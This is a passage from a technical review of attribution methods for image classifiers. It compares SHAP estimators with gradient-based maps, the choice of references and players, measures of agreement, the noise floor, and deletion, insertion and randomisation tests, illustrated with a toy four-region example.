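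Owen values depend on how the tree divides the image. For example, a classifier score of 6·x1·x2·x3 is nonzero only when regions 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and Shapley values give each of these regions 2 points. If the tree puts regions 1 and 2 in one half and regions 3 and 4 in the other, PartitionSHAP gives regions 1 to 4 the values (1.5, 1.5, 3, 0). If it pairs region 1 with region 3 instead, region 2 gets the 3 points. More evaluations don't remove this difference, because it comes from the tree and not from sampling.

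Rashid and colleagues describe how the software uses a fixed number of evaluations, repeatedly splitting the part with the largest total attribution. It therefore does not follow the tree down to single pixels everywhere, and parts in which positive and negative evidence cancel tend to stay whole and look unimportant. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, a worked example for photographs, recommends 300 to 500 evaluations and shows a finer map made with 5,000. The detail in such a map thus depends on the number of evaluations as well as the classifier.

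### Two estimators that use backpropagation

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP run backward passes through the network, like the methods in the previous section, instead of masking parts of the image.

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed to address saturation. It runs the network on the image and on a reference, and compares the two at every step. For each small component, it computes Shapley values and divides them by the change in the component's input to get a multiplier, which replaces the derivative in the backward pass. In the four-region classifier, going from black to the image raises x1 + x2 from 0 to 2 and min(x1 + x2, 1) from 0 to 1, so the multiplier for that step is ½, where the gradient would be 0. Multiplying ½ by the weight of 4 and by region 1's change of 1 gives 2 points for region 1. The full result, (2, 2, 2, 0), is correct.

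DeepSHAP doesn't always give exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee describe it as an approximation that treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear. It chains together values computed for the network's components, and even when those are correct, the result for the whole network generally isn't. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the product x1·x2·x3, with all inputs at 1 and a reference of 0. Shapley's rule gives each input ⅓. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 and then by x3, DeepSHAP gives ¼, ¼ and ½. If it starts with x2·x3, DeepSHAP gives ½, ¼ and ¼. DeepSHAP can therefore produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and no amount of extra computation would reveal this.

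GradientSHAP is another name for expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed so that attributions would be cheap enough to use during training. It averages IG over many reference images, but takes a shortcut. Instead of computing a whole path for each reference, it draws a random reference x′ and a random number α between 0 and 1, takes the gradient at that one point and averages over many draws:

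φ_i = average of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

The SHAP library's documentation describes IG values as "a bit different from SHAP values" and presents expected gradients as an adaptation that approximates SHAP values. But with more draws, expected gradients converge to IG averaged over the references, not to Shapley values. For the term 3·x1²·x2 with a black reference, they converge to (2, 1), while the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5).

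Using too few draws also causes error. With a black reference, the four-region classifier gives (4, 4, 2, 0) for every draw with α below ½ and (0, 0, 2, 0) for every draw above it. Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, uses five draws by default. Five draws can't split evenly, so the attributions for regions 1 and 2 are at best 1.6 or 2.4 instead of 2, and in one run out of 32 on average they are both 0. The SHAP library's default of 200 draws reduces the typical error to 0.14. Completeness does help detect this error, because regions 1 and 2 are wrong in the same direction and the attributions therefore don't sum to 6. Captum can report the difference between the actual and expected sums.

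By default, Captum also uses a reference of zeros and adds no noise to the image. With all settings at their defaults, its GradientSHAP therefore estimates IG from a single reference, using five random points.

The shared name can mislead readers of published comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) compared Grad-CAM, IG, Score-CAM and "SHAP" on microscope images of blood cells, some infected with malaria. Its formula for SHAP averages IG over background images, so the differences between its IG and SHAP maps come from the references and the sampling. They do not show how IG compares with Shapley values obtained by covering parts of the cell.

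### Choosing the reference image

Every estimator needs something to stand for "absent", and the choice can matter more than the estimator. The four-region image has these exact SHAP values:

| Reference | Score of reference | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | (2, 2, 2, 0) |
| White | 8 | (0, 0, 0, −2) |
| Mid-grey (0.5 everywhere) | 6 | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| Heavy blur (0.75 everywhere) | 7 | (0, 0, 0.5, −1.5) |
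| Average over black and white | 4 | (1, 1, 1, −1) |

The wheels get most of the credit when the reference is black and none when it is mid-grey. Two half-bright wheels have a total brightness of 1, so the mid-grey reference scores all 4 of the wheels' points before any region of the original image is added.

Black is a common choice of reference, even though it leaves black pixels without credit. Software often describes the reference as zeros, which does not always mean black. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) calls zeros the standard practice and notes that they equal the average input when the features are standardised. Many image networks take pixel values with the dataset's average colour already subtracted, so for them a reference of zeros is a roughly grey image.

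Blurring removes a photograph's detail but keeps its colours, so the map shows what the detail contributes. Inpainting fills a hole with colours from around it, so the replacement for a region depends on which of its neighbours are visible. It tends to fill a missing patch of sky with more sky, so the patch gets little credit even if the classifier uses it. According to the SHAP library's worked example for photographs, which demonstrates both methods, blurring is much faster.

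Averaging over many reference images avoids having to pick one. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) argues that a reference of one constant colour usually biases the attributions, and that averaging makes a single reference less likely to dominate the result. Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients did better than ordinary IG on 17 of 18 measures in tests on artificial data, mostly by a few percent. The data were not images, so this is weak evidence about photographs.

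Averaging the maps from several reference pictures is different from computing one map with the average picture as the reference. In the table, the black and white pictures average to mid-grey, but the averaged map gives each wheel 1 point while the mid-grey map gives it none. Using the average picture takes less computation because it needs only one reference, but Lundberg and Lee note that replacing missing inputs with their averages requires the model to be linear.

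Lundberg and Lee's starting definition, which averages over pictures that match the visible parts, works poorly on raw image data, although it sounds the most natural. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose every value is unique in the training set. Once one feature is known, only the input itself matches, so the first feature to join gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders of joining, every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. In a photograph, a few pixels normally identify one training picture, so the credit would be split almost equally. Sundararajan and Najmi call the version with one fixed reference Baseline Shapley and consider it useful because the user can choose a reference that suits the purpose of the explanation. When there is no obvious single reference, they suggest Random Baseline Shapley, which averages over references drawn from a distribution.

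Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, replaces the fixed reference image with random noise whose average and spread match the dataset. It gradually narrows the noise around the actual image and attributes the change in the classifier's average score along the way. They designed it to address a weakness of IG, which they demonstrated with a small bump in a function of two inputs. IG's attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the reference to the input being explained, even though the bump stayed far from that input. Reveal-IG showed the same effect, but more weakly. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, it came first or second on every measure they used, with its largest lead on those that take the sign of the attributions into account. The method needs 500 noisy copies per image, and its attributions add up to a difference in average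 scores over noisy images, not to the score of the photograph itself.

### Choosing the players

The choice of players changes the game. If the two wheels of the four-region image form a single player, that player gets 4 points, the amount by which blacking out both wheels would lower the score. As separate players, they get 2 each. If region 2 instead forms a player with region 3, that player also gets 4 points, but half come from a wheel and half from something else, and the map can't show which points came from which region.

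Single pixels avoid such mixtures, but there are too many of them for most estimators, and covering one pixel of a photograph rarely changes the score noticeably. The usual compromise is to use superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The software draws these patches without using the classifier's output, so a patch can straddle the edge of an object, and taking more samples won't fix that.

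Rashid and colleagues keep the adaptive splitting of PartitionSHAP but replace its rectangles with regions that follow the image content. Their method, ShapBPT, starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest value of colour range squared × area × the square root of the perimeter. This builds a tree in which large uniform areas such as sky tend to stay together. They reason that pixels of similar colour in a compact shape probably have similar Shapley values, so isolating an object should take fewer splits. Participants in a 20-person study preferred the resulting maps.

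Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) compared rectangles with ShapBPT's regions on five sets of images in *MorphoSHAP*, with mixed results. When they removed the highest-ranked parts first, the classifier's confidence dropped faster with ShapBPT's regions on four of the five sets. When they started from an empty picture and added the highest-ranked parts first, confidence rose faster with rectangles, also on four of the five. Regions that follow the outlines of objects may look better to people without performing better on both tests.

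Prabhakaran and colleagues' own method, MorphoSHAP, uses shapes as players. It finds connected bright and dark areas at many brightness levels, fills their holes, and labels each area by size and geometry, for example as a circle, a rectangle or an elongated shape. It then runs KernelSHAP on the class score with 1,024 coalitions, filling absent shapes with mid-grey. Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, a user can ask whether a class generally depends on small circles or large rectangles, which isn't possible with pixels or superpixels. These class-level summaries seem less reliable than the maps for single images. For street signs, the paper's appendix gives the share of rectangles as 46.2% in the text but 10% in the table the text cites.

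The background, meaning anything outside every shape, stays visible in every coalition and so receives no attribution. The attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the image and its output for a version with the shapes greyed out. When one shape lies inside another, the inner shape adds nothing if the outer one is already present. Each pixel's value in the map is the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it.

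In a 43-person study, participants who saw only the parts of an image that MorphoSHAP highlighted guessed the class correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for PartitionSHAP and 91.7% for Grad-CAM. MorphoSHAP also scored best on four of the five image datasets when parts were added and on three when parts were removed. But these tests added and removed whole shapes for MorphoSHAP, while the other methods each used their own units. Larger units change more of the image at every step, so part of MorphoSHAP's lead may come from the size of its units rather than how well it ranks them. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect MorphoSHAP to do worse where a classifier relies on fine texture, which has no clear shapes to serve as players.

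## Making the two maps comparable and measuring their agreement

A gradient map of a colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, while a SHAP map often has one number per region. The two maps may also explain different outputs or start from different references. Unless these choices match, a comparison mostly measures the differences between them. Sarpong and Commey's rule is that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a way of removing features and a path from the reference to the image.

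A plain gradient and KernelSHAP never meet that standard, and Sarpong and Commey think it would be strange if they agreed. The standard seems a little too strict. For the four-region image (1, 1, 1, 0), the gradient is (0, 0, 2, 2) and the SHAP values from a black reference are (2, 2, 2, 0). The maps differ in regions 1 and 2 because the score has levelled off there, which is a fact about the classifier. But we can draw such a conclusion only after ruling out simpler causes.

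### Aligning the maps

The first step is to make sure that both maps explain the same class. If one map explains the class that the network chose and the other explains the correct label, they explain different scores for every misclassified picture. This mistake is easy to miss because maps for different classes can look alike. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 for the scores of various digits, and the 3 is clearly visible in all of them. Both maps must also explain the same output, either the logit or the probability. Otherwise a user could attribute a change in ranking to the method when it comes from the choice of output, as when the bicycle's wheels tied with region 3 for the logit but outranked it for the probability.

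The two maps should also use the same reference. For the four-region image, Integrated Gradients (IG) and SHAP both give (2, 2, 2, 0) with a black reference and (0, 0, 0, −2) with a white one. Comparing IG from black with SHAP from white therefore gives two maps with no important region in common, even though the methods agree whenever they use the same reference. A plain gradient has no reference to match.

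The maps also need the same unit, which means adding up the pixel attributions within each of SHAP's regions. Spreading each SHAP value evenly over its region's pixels instead could give a low correlation even if the region totals matched perfectly, because the pixel attributions vary within a region while the spread SHAP values are constant. For a plain gradient, the sum over a region is the effect of brightening the whole region slightly. For IG, it is exactly the attribution IG would give the region if it were a single input. Both maps should contain totals, because averaging the gradient over each region's pixels would remove the advantage of large regions from only one map.

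A region's Shapley value is not always the sum of its inputs' Shapley values, so some differences remain after this step. Take the score x1·x2·x3, with all inputs at 1 and a black reference. IG and SHAP both give each input ⅓. If the first two inputs form one region, IG gives that region ⅔, but SHAP gives it ½ because the score now depends on two players instead of three. This is a real difference between the methods, so further alignment should not remove it.

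Signs and colour channels need the same treatment in both maps. SHAP treats a region's red, green and blue values together, so the gradient should also be summed over all three channels, with signs kept. Taking absolute values before summing changes the result. Derivatives of 3 and −3 add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 6, so a finely textured region could move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Anyone who wants absolute values should take them after summing, in both maps.

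Rescaling each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 also distorts signs. For example, (0, 0, 1, −1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes the two regions with no credit look half as important as the top one. *A matter of attitude* (2023) describes this effect in pictures of raw gradients, where pixels with a zero gradient have medium brightness.

Signs are harder to compare because the sign of a plain gradient and the sign of a SHAP value mean different things. In the four-region image, region 4 has a gradient of 2 but a SHAP value of −2 from a white reference, and both numbers mean that the score would be higher if region 4 were brighter. To compare signs, the user must first multiply the gradient by the difference between image and reference, which turns a map of sensitivity into one of credit. Without that step, only the absolute values are comparable, and they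 show where importance lies in each map but not its direction.

Finally, both maps need the same smoothing. Blurring removes pixel-level noise, which tends to raise the correlation between two maps that share a broad pattern. It also makes high correlations more likely by chance, because it leaves fewer independent values. The correlation between two unrelated maps of n independent values is typically about 1/√(n − 1) away from zero, which is 0.004 for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph but 0.14 for the 49 cells of a Grad-CAM grid. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) suggests that Grad-CAM may have given more consistent maps than LIME because its maps are smoother or because LIME itself is noisy.

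### Measures of agreement

Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the regions. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Without ties, Spearman's formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of regions, and d is the difference between a region's ranks in the two maps. If regions tie, each gets the average of their ranks, and the ordinary correlation of the ranks replaces the formula. For the four-region image, the gradient map and the SHAP map with a black baseline have a rank correlation of −0.58.

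Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked regions that two maps have in common. Two unrelated maps of n regions share k/n of them on average, so an overlap of 40% is no better than chance for the top two of five regions, but four times the chance level for the top five of fifty. In photographs, the chance level can be much higher than k/n because objects tend to be near the middle. If two maps both pick their top 10% of pixels at random from the central quarter of the picture, they overlap by 40% on average. A stricter baseline is the overlap between one method's map and the other method's map of a different photograph.

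Sign agreement, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define it, is the share of the top k that both maps include with the same sign. They rank features by absolute value for this purpose. It matters because absolute values can make opposite maps look identical, as in this example with five regions:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 |
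|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 5 | −4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Map B | −5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Region 1 is the strongest evidence for the class in map A and the strongest evidence against it in map B. The reverse is true of region 2. The signed rank correlation is −0.6, but the maps have identical absolute values, so the rank correlation of those values is 1 and their top-two overlap is 100%. The signs agree in two of the five regions (40%) and in neither of the top two. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports rank correlations with and without absolute values, which lets readers notice such a reversal.

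Rank correlation and top-k overlap can also differ widely because rank correlation gives every region equal weight. Suppose two maps of 100 regions have the same top five in the same order but rank the other 95 at random. Their top-five overlap is 100%, but their expected rank correlation is only 0.14. In a photograph with thousands of pixels with near-zero attribution, the order of those pixels can therefore largely determine the rank correlation.

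### The noise floor

A comparison between methods means little unless we know how much each method varies on its own. For SHAP, we can measure this by repeating the run with new samples. Two runs on the four-region classifier, each using ten joining orders, could give (2.8, 1.2, 2, 0) and (1.2, 2.8, 2, 0), which have a rank correlation of 0.2. Sarpong and Commey recommend measuring each method's error against a run with a larger budget before reporting a disagreement.

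Sampling noise also limits how well a SHAP map can match any other map. If two SHAP runs correlate at 0.64, even the noise-free SHAP map would correlate with a single run at only about 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

Retraining the network causes another kind of variation, because training starts from random weights and processes the pictures in random order. Two runs therefore produce different networks from the same data and design. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks of each of three designs on two sets of pictures. One group of 18-layer networks had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so no network was obviously better than the rest. For each picture, they computed the average map over the networks and the standard deviation at each pixel. They then divided the overall size of the average map by the overall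 size of the deviations to get a signal-to-noise ratio.

The plain gradient had a ratio of 0.44 to 0.59, so the variation between networks was about twice as large as what they had in common. SHAP did worst, at 0.25 to 0.42. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, and it didn't do so for every network.

A rough calculation makes these ratios easier to interpret. If each network's map is the shared average plus independent variation, the expected cosine similarity between two networks' maps (1 for proportional maps, 0 for unrelated ones) is about r²/(1 + r²), where r is the signal-to-noise ratio. For the 18-layer networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, this gives:

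| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Similarity between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.36 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |

Grad-CAM's lead comes partly from how it is computed. It sets negative values to zero, so values from different networks can't cancel when averaged, and its coarse grid removes fine variation.

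SHAP's low ratio doesn't show that it is a bad method. Woerl and colleagues point out that a method that closely tracks the features a network uses may also expose more of the differences between networks. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found real differences between networks when they trained pools of 100 small image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Among networks of similar accuracy, up to about half of the test pictures got different labels from at least two networks. A picture counts even if only one network labels it differently from the rest, which is more likely with so many networks, but the networks clearly did not all compute the same function.

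Apicella and colleagues also varied each source of randomness separately and measured top-k overlap between networks that gave a picture the same label. Changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the order of training pictures or the dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The gap was smaller for images than for tables of data. They suggest this may be partly because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 picture contains about 307 values, which makes accidental overlap more likely. Having more values makes some overlap almost certain, but the expected share by chance is 10% however many values there are.

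Woerl and colleagues found that fixing the starting weights raised the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, but the maps still highlighted different places. Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5-fold but requires training all 30. The averaged map shows what such networks have in common, so it can't replace a map of the one network that a hospital or carmaker uses.

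The relevant noise floor depends on the claim. A claim about one trained network needs repeated SHAP runs, because the gradient map and the SHAP map both come from that network. A claim about a type of classifier, or about what distinguishes bicycles from other things, also needs retrained networks.

### What comparisons have found

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues gave the name "disagreement problem" to conflicts between explanation methods over the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen such conflicts. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, which is why the proposed measures use ranks and signs. In 86% of responses to an online study, people either settled conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

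Krishna and colleagues ran six methods on an 18-layer network and 1,449 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.90 between KernelSHAP and LIME, but 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad. This contrast is weak evidence about whether SHAP is more reliable than gradients, because KernelSHAP and LIME are closely related and here used the same regions, taken from outlines of the objects, while the gradient methods had to rank every pixel. Krishna and colleagues did not compare gradient methods with SHAP on images because the units differed. They could have done so by summing the pixel scores within each region.

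Direct comparisons from 2026 mostly involve GradientSHAP rather than SHAP maps made by covering parts of the picture. In *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored maps of 250 photographs by how tightly the strongest fifth of the pixels cluster. On a 34-layer residual network, IG scored 116.03, GradientSHAP 116.31 and Grad-CAM 265.03. On VGG-16, an older design, IG scored 118.16, GradientSHAP 118.00 and Grad-CAM 197.82.

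IG and GradientSHAP have closely matching scores, but the score measures only how scattered a map is, so two maps can match even if they highlight different pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network by other rules, scored 119.09 on VGG-16 in its basic version. A score just under 120 therefore seems typical of finely scattered maps in general. Mesgari and colleagues suggest that IG and GradientSHAP look alike because both come from Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a method of dividing costs that depend on continuous quantities.

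In microscope images of blood cells, Kanamugire and Djoumessi marked a pixel as agreed when both maps exceeded their own average by more than one standard deviation. For IG and GradientSHAP, both the agreed pixels and those where the maps differed were scattered in a salt-and-pepper pattern. Two unrelated maps would produce the same pattern by chance. If each marks 16% of the pixels, as it would with normally distributed values, they coincide on about 2.5% of them. Scattered agreement is evidence that the maps are related only if it clearly exceeds that level.

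Score-CAM, which weights a network's filters by masking the image instead of using gradients, disagreed with Grad-CAM in connected areas. These areas lay near the parasite's outer edge in one network and inside the parasite in another. Disagreement over a connected area is more useful because someone can cover that area and see how the score changes.

### Why two methods agree

Methods can agree because they share a calculation step. IG, GradientSHAP and gradient times input all multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its difference from a reference, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad don't. On a tabular criminal-risk dataset, Krishna and colleagues found that gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, and the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, but pairs from different groups disagreed strongly.

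The same split appears in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), a study of predicting behaviour from brain scans. IG and gradient times input correlated at 0.96 or more in every configuration, while the plain gradient's correlation with IG fell as low as −0.35. The paper presents the high correlation as consistency between related methods, not as proof that either explanation is faithful.

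This effect can change a rank correlation from −1 to 1. Suppose five regions of an image differ from a black reference by 1, 0.4, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. One method gives average gradients of (1, 2, 1, 2, 1) and another gives (2, 1, 2, 1, 2), so their rank correlation is −1. Multiplying by the differences gives (1, 0.8, 0.15, 0.1, 0) and (2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.05, 0), which have the same order and therefore a rank correlation of 1. The multiplication is right for dividing credit among the regions, but here the agreement comes entirely from the differences between the image and the reference.

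To check for this, a user can use the absolute difference between the image and the reference as a third map, which requires no classifier. If this map matches the absolute values of the IG and SHAP maps as well as those two maps match each other, their agreement provides no evidence about the classifier.

Developers can also train a network to increase agreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds this consensus to the training objective, which lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement. High agreement on such a network is therefore partly a result of how it was trained.

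Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have less in common, for example when IG matches a SHAP map made by covering regions, because the result is then less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm. Both maps can still mislead in the same way, as when IG and SHAP both give 2 points to a wheel even though removing it wouldn't lower the score.

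## Testing the maps by removing pixels and randomising the network

Two attribution maps can agree and both mislead, so researchers also test maps against the classifier. Some tests change the image to see whether the pixels a map ranks highest affect the score most. Others change the classifier to see whether the map changes with it. Sarpong and Commey consider testing a map harder than producing one, because there is no correct map to compare it with. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

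### Deletion and insertion

Deletion, also called pixel flipping, removes the most important parts of an image first:

1. Rank the pixels or regions from most to least important according to the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked one with a fill, such as black, and record the class score.
3. Replace the next one as well, record the new score, and continue until only fill remains.
4. Add up the recorded scores.

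The sum corresponds to the area under a curve of the score against the number of pixels removed. A smaller area is better because it means the score fell early. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

The four-region image (1, 1, 1, 0) has a score of 6. Its SHAP map from a black reference is (2, 2, 2, 0), so one possible removal order is 1, 2, 3, 4. With a black fill, the scores after each step are 6, 2, 0 and 0, which total 8. The gradient map is (0, 0, 2, 2), so one possible order is 3, 4, 1, 2, with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0, which total 12. Averaged over all ways of breaking the ties, the total is 8.7 for SHAP, 13 for the gradient and 12.3 for a random order. The gradient does worse than chance because it ranks region 4 joint first, and a black fill leaves that region unchanged.

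Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, ran this test on real networks, using 100 handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 photographs from ImageNet. They stopped after removing 5% of the pixels, which is about 39 pixels in a digit. They filled the gaps by inpainting from the surrounding 3 pixels in digits and 5 in photographs. The median areas were as follows, where lower is better:

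| Method | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 3.49 | not run |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 3.53 | 4.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.58 | 5.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 5.10 | 4.81 |

Shapley sampling clearly beat both gradient methods on digits. It replaced pixels with black, which differed from the test's fill, so it didn't have the advantage of matching the test. But it used far more computation. Its 25 removal cycles take almost 20,000 evaluations if every pixel is a player, while Integrated Gradients (IG) used 10 steps and SmoothGrad 10 noisy copies, both fewer than their inventors recommend. SmoothGrad came last on digits, even at the noise level that suited it best, but beat IG on photographs. Maess and colleagues left Shapley sampling out of the photograph test because it took too much computation, so its result on digits may not carry over to photographs.

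### Removing pixels makes unnatural images

Deleting pixels can lower the network's score because the pixels carried evidence, or because the altered image is unlike any in the training data. It can also raise the score. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) used a black rectangle to cover part of the farmland in an overhead image, and the network's score for agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

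In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how far such altered images lie from normal ones in the network's internal features. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from abnormal images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. The network confidently assigned a class to most images that contained only fill.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It removes the top-ranked pixels from all training and test pictures, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network was trained on pictures with gaps, a drop is more likely to reflect lost information. But ROAR measures how much useful information remains in the pictures, not which information the original network used. For example, if every bicycle picture loses one wheel, the new network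 can learn to use the other. ROAR also needs a new round of training for every attribution method and every fraction of pixels removed.

ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the original network and replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps harder to detect. This also reduces another problem with ROAR, where the retrained network could learn the class from the outline of a gap, such as a bicycle-shaped hole.

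Like inpainting in SHAP, more realistic fills can put back the evidence they are meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them, where the fill just adds more snow. They found that existing fills that removed more information produced less natural images. They propose generating a separate fill for each network, by optimising an image until the input to the network's last layer is zero. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and keeping images natural, but two networks are no longer tested in exactly the same way.

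### The fill can decide the winner

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion ranking was more stable, but they don't take this as a sign of reliability. Insertion starts from an unnatural image, so it favours whichever map most quickly restores an image similar to those the network was trained on.

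The choice of fill also matters for a plain weighted sum. In the cat score from the first section, pixel 1 has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 56, while pixel 4 has a weight of 2.0 and a value of 2. Blacking out pixel 1 lowers the score by 11.2, compared with 4 for pixel 4, so a black fill favours gradient times input, IG and SHAP from black, which all rank pixel 1 higher. Darkening each pixel by one unit instead lowers the score by 0.2 for pixel 1 and by 2 for pixel 4, which favours the plain gradient.

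Picard and colleagues use random noise for the second case, but their proof has a sign error. Their noise brightens pixels on average, which raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so the best deletion order is the reverse of the order the gradient gives. Their conclusion holds for noise that darkens pixels on average. In both cases the best order depends only on the weights, so the error doesn't affect their broader point.

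A black fill especially favours a SHAP map with a black reference, because the test and the map both use partly blacked-out pictures. The table below shows this for the four-region image. It ranks regions by absolute attribution, averages over ties and adds up the score's distance from 6 after each of the four steps. A higher total is better.

| Map | Black fill | White fill |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP from black | 15.3 | 2 |
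| SHAP from white | 9.3 | 8 |
| Plain gradient | 11 | 7 |
| Random order | 11.7 | 5 |

Each SHAP map scores best when the fill matches its reference and does worse than a random order when it doesn't. A fairer test uses a fill that none of the methods used, or several fills. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills. But an average can hide a reversal like the one in the table, so it's better to report the separate scores as well. Picard and colleagues found that rankings still depended on the fill when they combined the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score.

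### Deletion ignores the size of the attributions

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the attributions. The maps (2.1, 2, 1.9, 0) and (5.9, 0.06, 0.04, 0) both rank the four regions in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, so both get a deletion score of 8 with a black fill. But the first map spreads the importance over three regions, while the second puts almost all of it in one. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that a map has the right degree of concentration, which is what attribution entropy measures.

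Bhatt and colleagues' definition of faithfulness leads to a test that uses the sizes of the attributions. It removes groups of regions and correlates the change in the score with the sum of each group's attributions. For all six pairs of regions and a black fill, the correlation is 0.73 for the evenly spread map, 0.25 for the concentrated one and −0.42 for the plain gradient. The result still depends on the fill and the size of the groups.

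None of these tests measures whether a map is useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a version of Bhatt and colleagues' test were all poor predictors of how useful maps were in practice. This limits what the scores can be used for, though a map can be faithful without being helpful.

### Rankings change with the measure

Few comparisons from 2025 and 2026 include both gradient methods and SHAP maps made by covering parts of the image, but those limited to one family also show that results depend heavily on the measure. Katakam tested a network that decides whether metal or rubber objects dominate a computer-generated scene. The plain gradient, IG and a random map all had a deletion score of 0.479, so the test didn't distinguish either method from chance.

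Measures of location did separate the methods, but which method did better depended on the measure. IG's highest-ranked pixel fell on an object in 29% of scenes, compared with 11% for SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad's map overlapped more with the objects as a whole (0.18 against 0.11). Grad-CAM even had the best deletion score on one of the sets of 8 by 8 pictures where its highest value always missed the relevant pixels.

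Insertion and deletion scores can also conflict. Gu and colleagues divided photographs into 64 regions and searched for the best order of regions by running the network on partly covered images. For a 101-layer network, one of their changes to a step-by-step search raised its insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened its deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142.

Gu and colleagues report that search methods are the most faithful and describe Shapley-style methods as only moderately faithful. But a search that picks regions by how much they raise the score optimises almost the same quantity that insertion measures. Its success therefore shows that the search works, but is little evidence of how well SHAP divides credit.

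### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced a test that doesn't require filling in removed pixels. It replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the map before and after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. A related test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

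Randomising the weights changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps but barely changed the Guided Backprop maps, even when every layer was randomised. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives clean, sharp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are Guided Backprop maps multiplied by Grad-CAM maps, also barely changed. Both kinds of guided map looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

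For IG and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. After several blocks of layers were randomised, the maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline, and their absolute values still correlated with those of the original maps. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel differences, so even random gradients produce a map that looks like the image. Attribution entropy requires absolute values, so computing it from an IG map discards the signs, which are the part of the map that responds most clearly to the network's weights.

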